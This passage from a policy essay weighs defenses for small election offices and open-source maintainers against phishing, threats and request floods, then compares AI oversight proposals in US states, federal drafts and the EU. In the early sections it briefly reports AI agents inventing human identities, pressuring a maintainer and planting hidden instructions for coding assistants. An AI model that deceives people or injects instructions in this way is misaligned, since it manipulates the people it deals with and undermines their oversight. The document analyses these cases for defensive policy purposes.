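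A rule that requires a human is also hard to enforce against an agent that lies. MJ Rathbun's account identified it as an OpenClaw agent, so Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI, but the agent in the British test invented human identities. Asking contributors to explain their changes will catch people who paste in code they don't understand, but a capable model can explain code very well.

A flood could also make capture easier. The accounts that pressed Collin complained about his backlog, and Jia Tan gained power by helping to clear it. An attacker with enough agents could create the backlog, complain about it through other accounts, and then offer to help the maintainer clear it.

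### One gatekeeper and many observers

Many open-source projects are close to a weakest-link system when approving code, because one exhausted maintainer can let in something that affects millions of people. Detecting bad code is closer to Varian's best-shot case, because any outsider can raise the alarm, as Freund did. The member of the public who examined the suspicious code in July 2026 had no position in the project either.

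Outsiders can help only if they have something to inspect and enough time to do it. XZ's users could take apart the package they had downloaded, and the slow schedule of Linux releases gave Freund five weeks before most servers would have installed it. He was also lucky that the backdoor slowed down logins, because otherwise he might never have looked for it. As with other best-shot defenses, each user may leave the checking to somebody else.

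Three incidents are too few to estimate how often this kind of pressure works, and they are a biased sample because maintainers publicize the attacks they resist, while backdoors that nobody finds go unrecorded. The nine bad runs out of 43 show how often one model misbehaved in an unusual test, not how often maintainers would give in. Only one agent in that test is known to have made a sustained attempt to win over a maintainer, and its attempt was clumsy.

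Fewer people watch election offices and town halls in this way. Anyone can compare two versions of an open-source program, but outsiders usually can't see that a clerk changed a voter's record because of a forged email. Paper ballots are an exception, since observers from both parties can watch a recount.

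## Which defenses work for small offices, and who should run them?

In open-source software, strangers sometimes catch what a tired maintainer would miss, but a county clerk's office has to rely on its own staff and whoever has agreed to help. The right defense also depends on the form of attack, since a phone call that exposes a forged email does nothing about a death threat. The usual defense against forged emails is training people to recognize them, but large experiments have found that this helps very little.

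### Training people to spot phishing

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an eight-month randomized trial that UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, ran on 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee got a fake phishing email about once a month. In four of the five groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a lesson about phishing, taken or adapted from a commercial training company's material. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error page.

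The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. These are the results for five of the ten emails:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, average of trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

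Which email people received affected how often they clicked far more than training did, and training made almost no difference with the most convincing email. In an office of ten people who click independently at the trial's average rates, training would cut the chance that at least one clicks from about 77% to 72%.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better. People who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it.

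One reason for the weak results is that only people who clicked saw a lesson, typically about 10% of recipients. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who abandoned one, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself helped, because people who finished a plain-text page showed no such benefit.

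By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. That is close to the roughly 64% expected if everyone had been equally likely to click on each email, so the clicks didn't come from a small group of careless people. An office can't solve the problem by retraining its few worst clickers, and an attacker who keeps trying has a good chance of fooling someone who was careful before.

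Earlier trials were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed about 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months. In the group offered voluntary training after a mistake, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group not offered it. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit from training, but an email warning of consequences for the next mistake worked just as well. The useful part of training may be the reminder that phishing exists, which costs almost nothing to send.

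More favorable results often come from studies that track click rates over time without an untrained comparison group. At the university in Braunschweig, 5.3% and 7.0% of staff clicked on fake password emails in two exercises in 2024, and 4.1% clicked on a similar email later. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had become more alert, but they also mention vacations and inactive accounts as possible explanations. Training companies' success figures deserve the same caution if they only compare customers before and after training. Click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, so a company could show a large improvement by ending with emails that are easier to recognize as fake.

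### Limiting what one mistake can do

Even if some people will always click on phishing links, an office can make those clicks less harmful. Czybik and colleagues call technical controls the most reliable protection against phishing, although their experiment didn't test any.

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. That would matter a great deal in Minnesota, where 58% of reported incidents involved a compromised account or password. But an impostor can ask for the code too, as some people posing as senior federal officials did. A physical security key is harder to get around because it works only with the genuine website.

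With limited privileges, each account can do only what its owner's job requires. In the 2016 break-in through a county employee's login, such a limit apparently kept the intruder from altering any other county's voter records.

Confirming requests through a second channel works against fake requests that look genuine. If a clerk gets an email asking to change a supplier's bank details, the clerk calls the supplier at a number already on file. The attacker then has to control the phone line as well as the email. Calling a number given in the email provides no protection, and now that voices can be cloned, neither does recognizing a caller's voice. Each check takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to require one only for payments, password resets, changes to voter records and other requests that could do serious harm.

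Two-person approval requires a second official to agree to a request. It adds little if both officials rely on the same forged email, so the second should check the request some other way, such as by calling the person it claims to be from. An office with one employee would have to borrow its second approver from a neighboring county or the state, and an attacker could then block urgent work by keeping that person busy.

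The earlier example of 100 offices, each with a 5% chance of falling to an attack, shows why these controls can achieve more than training. If training cuts each office's risk by an eighth, roughly as in the hospital trial, the chance that at least one falls is still 99%. If multi-factor login stops nine attacks in ten, that chance drops to 39%. The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the real rate will depend on the type of login and the attacker's skill.

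### What filters can catch

A filter is meant to stop malicious email before anyone reads it. According to *Out Phishing* (2025), an article in the trade magazine HealthTech, UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, but even a filter that worked 99.9% of the time could let about 15,000 malicious ones through.

Language models can now judge an email's purpose, while older filters looked mainly for known bad links and senders. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognized well over 90% of the phishing emails in their test, with few false alarms. An office's real mail is a harder test because attacks are a tiny share of it. If ten emails in 10,000 are attacks, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 109 emails, of which 100 are legitimate. A company might accept that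 many false alarms, but a clerk would have to read all 109 emails because some would be from residents asking how to vote.

Filters work better when they can compare many emails, because a campaign may reuse sender names, as the one in Braunschweig did. A service that handles mail for a hundred towns might notice the repeated names, which a town clerk who receives only one of the emails can't do.

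### Protecting officials from harassment

Address confidentiality gives an official a substitute mailing address and keeps the real one out of public files such as property and voter records. This makes threats at home harder to carry out, but it works poorly once data companies have copied the real address. Address confidentiality also does little against phishing, because the attacker needs only a work email address and a job title, which public offices can rarely hide. Czybik and colleagues recommend removing only unnecessary personal details.

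Some officials might want to hide their names too. Suppose a county stops naming the people who check signatures on mail ballots. A stranger can no longer look them up and threaten them, but residents also can't find out whether one of them works for a candidate or rejects an unusual number of ballots from one neighborhood.

Anonymity can even make capture easier. In the model of bribes and threats, the official's cost of doing the favor, *c*, includes the risk of getting caught. If anonymity lowers *c* from 10 to 6, anyone who already knows the official's identity can capture that person for 40% less. Local insiders are the most likely to know it, so anonymity protects better against distant strangers than against the local elites that Bardhan and Mookherjee worried about. A county could reduce the problem by keeping the names in a sealed register that auditors and courts can open, but a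 theft of the register would expose everyone on it at once.

For most officials, publishing the name and withholding the home address is a better compromise. Residents need to know who made a decision, but they rarely need to know where that person lives.

Prosecution, which is meant to deter threats, reaches few of the people who make them. From 2021 to 2024, the Justice Department's election threats task force received more than 2,000 reports, opened more than 100 investigations and prosecuted 21 cases, according to Raw Story's *Risks of violent election threats skyrocket as Trump DOJ 'dismantles' protections* (2026), which cites The Guardian. That is about one prosecution for every 100 reports. Many of the reported messages were probably offensive but legal, so the share of actual crimes that led to charges was higher.

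A federal task force is useful because the person making the threat may live far from the target. In one case on the Justice Department's list, prosecutors in Florida charged Richard Kantwill with sending threats to people including Colorado's secretary of state. Local police have taken on more of the work of securing elections since 2020, as Lopez (2026) reported in *As American elections become more tense, officials are turning to local police*. They can guard a building, but they would struggle to arrest someone 2,000 miles away, and even the FBI may be unable to reach someone abroad.

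Nikki Fisher, former chief election security officer for Oregon's secretary of state, said in October 2026 that the task force "appears to be defunct in practice" and that no new cases had followed. A month later federal authorities charged a man with mailing 700 envelopes of powder to election offices. Federal prosecution therefore hadn't stopped altogether, but a mailing of that size is harder to ignore than an email to one clerk.

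Legal aid and trained deputies limit the damage when deterrence fails. A lawyer paid by the state or an association can tell a clerk whether a frightening letter has any legal force, and can answer a baseless complaint so the clerk can keep working. The clerk also doesn't have to choose between obeying and paying a large legal bill. This reduces the harm an attacker can threaten, although a criminal investigation is still an ordeal, even with a free lawyer.

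An attacker gains less by driving out a clerk if a deputy already knows the job. Offices with no full-time staff can't keep a deputy in reserve, but several small counties could share one, as long as an attacker doesn't target them all at once.

### Coping with a flood of requests

Triage means sorting requests so the urgent ones don't wait behind the rest. An office can put those with legal deadlines first, group requests for the same records, and publish those records online so one answer serves everyone. Simple matching fails when software words each request differently, but a language model can still group them by the records sought. A request may contain hidden instructions aimed at that model, like those an agent planted for coding assistants in the British test, so letting the model sort requests is safer than letting it refuse them.

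Limits on repeat requests cap the hours an office must spend on any one person. An attacker can easily get around the cap by using a thousand false names, but it does restrict a reporter investigating the office, who is among the people most likely to reach it.

Identity checks make the limits harder to evade, but they also keep out some citizens. Suppose an office gets 40 genuine requests a month and an attacker adds 360 false ones. A check that stops 95% of the false requests and discourages 10% of the genuine requesters leaves 54 requests instead of 400. Four residents give up, perhaps because they lack the right document or don't want the county to know who is asking. If each request takes an hour, the other 36 get an answer within about a week and a half. Without the check, all 40 might have waited up to ten weeks.

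In a normal month, the same check turns away four residents and stops no attackers. An office could therefore use it only while the number of requests exceeds a published threshold. An attacker who wants to keep residents out can still send just enough requests to keep the check on.

### Pooled protection with local decisions

Most of these defenses are too expensive for a small office to run alone. A township can't employ a security expert, a lawyer and a spare clerk. The usual answer is to share the protection but leave decisions to each office. For example, a state or a shared service monitors the computers, filters the mail and, after an attack, sends experts, while the county still counts its own votes.

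The federal government built much of this protection for elections after 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, offered election offices free, optional services. It also paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a network for sharing warnings among offices. *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026), testimony by the head of the Brennan Center's elections program, reports that CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and more than 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024. The country has more than 10,000 such jurisdictions, so the cybersecurity assessments reached at most about one in 14.

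States have their own versions. Some employ "cyber navigators", security specialists who visit local offices, look for weaknesses and help fix them. The Brennan Center recommends expanding these programs and adding similar help with legal work and communications. Georgia's emergency management agency scans election offices' systems for flaws.

Keeping decisions local limits what someone who controls the shared service can do. A service that can see a county's network but can't edit its voter list is much less useful to an attacker than one that can do both. But some tools need dangerous powers to be useful. The Texas towns' supplier had to be able to install programs on their machines, and the ransomware reached them through that access.

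A shared service can reduce the average damage while making a disaster more likely. Suppose each of 100 offices has a 5% chance of being breached each year if it defends itself. A shared service cuts that to 1%, but intruders have a 2% chance of breaching the service and reaching every office through it. The average number of breached offices drops from five to about three, while the chance that all 100 are breached rises from practically zero to 2%. If two independent services protect 50 offices each, the average stays the same, and the chance that all 100 are breached falls to 0.04%.

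The two services also need separate funders. In 2025 Homeland Security stopped funding both EI-ISAC and its larger counterpart for state and local governments generally.

### When the federal government withdrew

Those cuts were part of a much wider withdrawal. CISA reduced its services to election offices, and the government fired the experts who managed those services or put them on leave. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In 2026 it eliminated a central command post that handled emergencies around Election Day, ended mandatory election-law training for prosecutors and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026). It also deleted a 281-page guide to prosecuting election crimes and fired most of the lawyers in the section that handled those crimes,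 as Pagliery (2026) reported in *The Justice Department Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps*.

Few state or local governments replaced what election offices lost in the cuts. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local government had provided no additional resources in response, and only 6% said the response had fully made up for their losses. These are officials' opinions, and officials seldom say they have enough money, but 6% is very low even allowing for that.

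Some substitutes for federal support have appeared. By April 2026 at least 13 states had bought memberships in the larger information-sharing center, which now charges for services the federal government used to fund. Former CISA experts helped start the Election Security Exchange, which publishes threat analysis and advice. Norden says no state or charity can replace federal intelligence about foreign threats.

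The protections that survived best were those that local offices already owned. Between 2018 and 2024, Congress provided more than $1 billion for election security, and the share of votes cast on paper rose from 82% in 2016 to 98% in 2024. Paper ballots and the machines that count them stay in the county even if a president quickly ends a monitoring service. Funding had begun to shrink well before 2025. Congress appropriated $805 million in the three years before 2020 and $205 million from then until late 2024.

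The 2026 midterms ran smoothly without the lost services, so we can't claim that the cuts damaged the election. But the cuts may have left intrusions undiscovered, because unmonitored offices report far fewer of them.

A small office is in more danger when its protector turns against it than when its protector withdraws. *Inside Trump's Effort to "Take Over" the Midterm Elections* (Clark and Fifield, 2026) reports that by April 2026 at least 75 nonpartisan career staff had left federal agencies that safeguarded elections, and that the new political appointees included ten people who had helped Trump try to overturn the 2020 result. The Justice Department had set up a task force to prosecute people who threatened election officials, but on October 29, 2026, it sent letters to officials nationwide warning that it could prosecute the officials themselves (Raw Story, *'Meant to intimidate'*,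 2026). *Inside the unprecedented threats election officials are facing ahead of mid-terms* (Langfitt, 2026) reports that hundreds of election officials had met in September to discuss how to defend the midterms, including against interference by the federal government.

An office that relies on a shared protector also gives it sensitive information. A security assessment lists the office's weaknesses, and an address confidentiality program holds the home addresses of people who fear for their safety. If the protector's leaders turn hostile, they will have all of it. This is a reason for a protector to delete what it doesn't need, and for local offices to keep enough skill to manage for a few weeks without help.

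States are well placed to run most of these services, since they are close enough to know their counties and large enough to employ experts. But a state can bully its counties, just as the federal government can, and a poor state may not fund the services. Letting counties choose between a state service and one run by an association of counties or a nonprofit would be safer, with guaranteed notice before either ends. The federal government would still need to investigate foreign attackers and people who send threats across state lines.

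### Warnings between offices

Having many targets gives defenders one direct advantage, since the first office to notice an attack can warn the rest. Suppose an attacker writes to 100 offices, ten a day, and 10% of recipients click. Without warnings, about ten offices click. People report heavily tailored emails less often than generic ones, but at the 16% rate from Francia and colleagues' survey, the chance that at least one of the first ten offices reports the attack is still 83%. If a warning that night halves the click rate, the total falls to between five and six.

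Ordinary employees can spot phishing attacks. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports let a company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, and that people kept reporting over a long period without creating too much work for the security team. Separate election offices, unlike a company, don't share one security team that everyone knows, so they first have to agree on whom to tell.

Even if the attacker writes to all 100 offices at once, a warning may arrive before the serious damage. In Nevada, malicious software was on the state's systems for up to three months before anyone discovered the attack. During a delay like that, a warning can help by prompting an office to reset passwords and search its computers.

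Attackers can also forge warnings. A clerk who has learned to act fast on security alerts may click on a fake one, so senders of genuine alerts should leave out links and direct the clerk to look up the details on a site the office already uses. Each false alarm also makes the next warning less believable.

Above all, officials have to trust whoever collects the reports. In June 2025 hackers broke into an online candidate portal run by Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, and replaced candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Fontes called in state officials immediately but delayed telling CISA because his office had "lost confidence" that the agency would cooperate in good faith. The same hackers reportedly had other targets, who could have used an earlier warning.

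## Which proposals for AI oversight spread authority, and how?

Lawmakers are still deciding how to divide authority over AI, whereas election offices inherited their division of authority. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies develop. The proposals differ in who decides, how many bodies must agree, what evidence those bodies see, and what happens if they don't respond. If an overseer never responds, the developer can release a model only if the rules don't require approval first.

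### State laws in California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. This threshold can miss capable models trained efficiently. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

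In California, developers decide whether to release a model without needing outside approval. The state attorney general can sue afterward for up to $1 million per violation. The state's evidence is mostly what developers write about themselves, plus anything their employees report.

New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

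Both laws mainly require disclosure, so the second added paperwork for developers without giving anyone a veto. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too, so in effect the stricter deadline applies in both states.

Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, concerns the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It required developers, and the businesses using their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses had to assess the system's effects every year, tell people when it had helped make a decision against them, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The attorney general alone could enforce the law and could demand to see the assessments. The legislature postponed it before it took effect, and it has since become the test case in the court fight over state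 AI laws, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

### The fight over preemption

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have moved to fill the gap. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced 1,561 AI-related bills in early 2026. Opponents of this patchwork have repeatedly asked Congress to preempt state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again that November.

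In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. But an executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling. Six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

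In June 2026 Trump signed another order, setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. PPC Land reported that the signed version gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had canceled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text, telling reporters he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Companies can decline the review, so the government can't delay a release by failing to respond.

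Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one state's rule on development can affect the whole country. Rules on use, like Colorado's, can more easily differ from state to state.

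According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call notes that the draft doesn't distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards, so the draft would centralize the writing of the rules but not their enforcement.

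The draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks similar to California's, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For a long violation, that is much harsher than SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while a year of maximum daily federal penalties would be 73%. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a year of those daily penalties would be only 0.7%. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also calls for audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release.

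Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". A ceiling would stop states from going beyond the federal standard, which a floor allows them to do. Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

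Congress is now less likely to preempt state AI laws on the administration's terms, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, but it would still need Trump's signature (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Until Congress acts, states can keep passing laws and the administration can keep challenging them in court.

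### Auditors that developers hire

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord's four layers of protection are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

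The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a plan for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

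The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must set the standards those auditors would presumably check. Each company hires its own auditor, and nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump planned to create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board might provide an outside check, but that would depend largely on who sat on it and what it could order.

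Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for legislation from June 2026, would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Other experts could then check the evaluator's work. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and enough access to the models. But one favorable review would satisfy the requirement, so a developer could look for the most lenient qualified evaluator.

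### Licensed verification bodies

Other proposals would have the government license the private bodies that check developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this a regulatory market. The government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of a serious accident, and licenses several competing organizations to work out how to achieve them. A developer chooses one and follows its rules, and the government can withdraw the license of any organization that gets poor results.

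SB 813, a California bill from 2025, applied a similar idea. It would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who earned a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Certification was to be voluntary, so a developer whose certifier never answered could still have released its model, but without that protection. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

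Under this design, several bodies check models, but each model needs approval from only one. If three verifiers are strict and one is lax, a developer who wants an easy certificate can go to the lax one. The public then relies on the government to notice and withdraw that verifier's license, but the government may not have the evidence to do so until a certified model causes harm.

### A federal test with a deadline

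The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, would test every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the results.

The institute concludes that the requirement would work only as well as CAISI could keep up with releases. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and CAISI can finish 20 tests on time. A third of the models would come out without a completed test, even though testing was mandatory. Removing the deadline would fix this but would let an understaffed agency hold up every release.

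### Evaluators inside companies and a power to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give government much more power than the accord does. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development.

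Under the rules Parekh describes, developers would have to assess a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before anyone sells it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the model. The government could block a training run or a release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that reach dangerous levels of capability without matching safeguards. In September he had also considered limiting the computing power companies could use for capabilities research.

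The evaluators would have employee-like access, so they could check whether a company's safety practices worked as described. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners bank regulators station inside banks. The evaluators would see far more than a state office that receives a developer's published report. Anthropic has already voluntarily started working with embedded evaluators.

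Amodei's plan spreads the collection of evidence among developers, licensed testers and embedded evaluators, but it concentrates the power to stop a dangerous model in a government agency. Parekh calls the result close to a license to train. However, a company must have a license before it starts training. If the law gave the agency only a power to block, training would continue unless the agency acted.

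The speed limit, by contrast, would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, even if no official acted. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version.

Such ideas may take a while to become law. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company was still working out whether and how to put Amodei's ideas on pacing into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a bill in circulation shows what a company is asking for, whatever it recommends in its essays. In November OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh notes that they proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

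### The European Union's division of work

The European Union's AI Act divides authority by the kind of product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. National authorities in the 27 member countries supervise most systems with a specific high-risk use, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 but moved to postpone them.

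Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to release a model. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and, if necessary, have the Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so the office doesn't have to rely only on developers for warnings.

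A single national authority can act alone against a high-risk system. If Portugal's authority finds a hiring system dangerous and the developer fails to fix it, Portugal can restrict the system at home, and must then notify the Commission and the other countries. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified.

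Inaction therefore has opposite effects in the two halves of the European system. A dangerous model stays on the market if the AI Office does nothing, whereas one country's restriction spreads to others if their national authorities do not act.

### Protecting whistleblowers

All of these bodies depend on knowing what happens inside AI companies, and employees often know first. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports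 of illegal conduct.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Obernolte–Trahan draft also includes federal whistleblower standards.

Whistleblowing spreads authority more widely than the other arrangements, because any employee can report a problem to the authorities without anyone's consent. But the employee can't stop a release, and a report is useful only if the official who receives it has the power to act. If every employee stays silent, the overseers may have to rely on the company's own account.

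### The case for many overseers

Supporters of state regulation argue for trying several rules because nobody yet knows which ones work. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* says states are the place to "test, iterate, compare, and contrast regulatory approaches" that could improve later federal policy. It also argues that states are better suited to local needs because they deliver most government services, are closer to the people and have earned more of their trust.

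These arguments are most convincing for laws on how people use AI. If Colorado requires human review of rejected loan applications and Utah doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to borrowers. They have much less to compare if California regulates how a model is trained and people in both Colorado and Utah use that model. Fitting laws to local conditions also matters less for catastrophic risks, because a biological weapon is about equally dangerous in every state.

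State laws also make capture harder, because companies that persuade Congress to do nothing still have to persuade lawmakers in California and New York. Carson told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. Amodei also wants federal law to mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. According to Parekh, he intends his principles for state and foreign laws as well as federal ones.

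Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, addresses a different kind of capture and argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection also applies to private auditors, because a company's influence over a paid auditor doesn't depend on how many auditors there are.

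### The case for one national regulator

Supporters of a single national rulebook object mainly to inconsistency between state laws. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, an analyst who supports national transparency rules, as warning that 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". A developer that had to describe the same model in many formats might produce a lot of documents with little useful information for the public. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argues that the real choice is between a federal law limited to transparency and "intrusive state regimes" with audits, liability and even criminal penalties.

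State laws on frontier safety have so far been less inconsistent than these warnings suggest, because New York deliberately moved its law closer to California's. But hundreds of other AI bills are pending or already law, and small companies have fewer lawyers to track them.

Scarce expertise is a stronger reason for a national regulator. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies want to hire them. If every state tried to build a testing team, most would probably fail. Trahan's office says that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier developers, one government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

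Speed could favor either national or state oversight. A national agency with its own experts could respond to a dangerous model in days, without negotiating with 50 states. But that agency would have to exist first, and California and New York had both passed frontier safety laws while Congress was still debating drafts. Obernolte and his supporters also make a different argument about speed, that a clear national framework would help American companies innovate and keep their lead over other countries.

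As a compromise, a national team could do the technical testing and share its results with the states, leaving each state free to act on them. That would make good use of scarce experts without giving one government sole power to respond, but an error in the national tests would mislead every state.

### Who can act, and what silence means

| Arrangement | Decision rule | If the overseers stay silent |
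|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer releases the model; the state's attorney general can sue afterward | The release goes ahead |
| Colorado's law, as passed in 2024 | A business uses the system; the attorney general can sue afterward | The use continues |
| Federal review under the June 2026 order | The developer chooses whether to take part | The release goes ahead |
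| Obernolte–Trahan draft | The developer releases the model; state attorneys general can each enforce federal standards | The release goes ahead |
| Proposed CAISI test | One federal body tests the model but can't block it | The release goes ahead after the deadline |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company hires its own auditor, who can't block a release | The release goes ahead |
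| Licensed verifiers, as in SB 813 | Any one licensed body can certify a model | The developer can release the model but lacks the legal protection |
| Amodei's power to block | A government agency can stop training or release | Training continues, unless the law requires permission first |
| Amodei's speed limit | The law sets a waiting period | The company must still wait |
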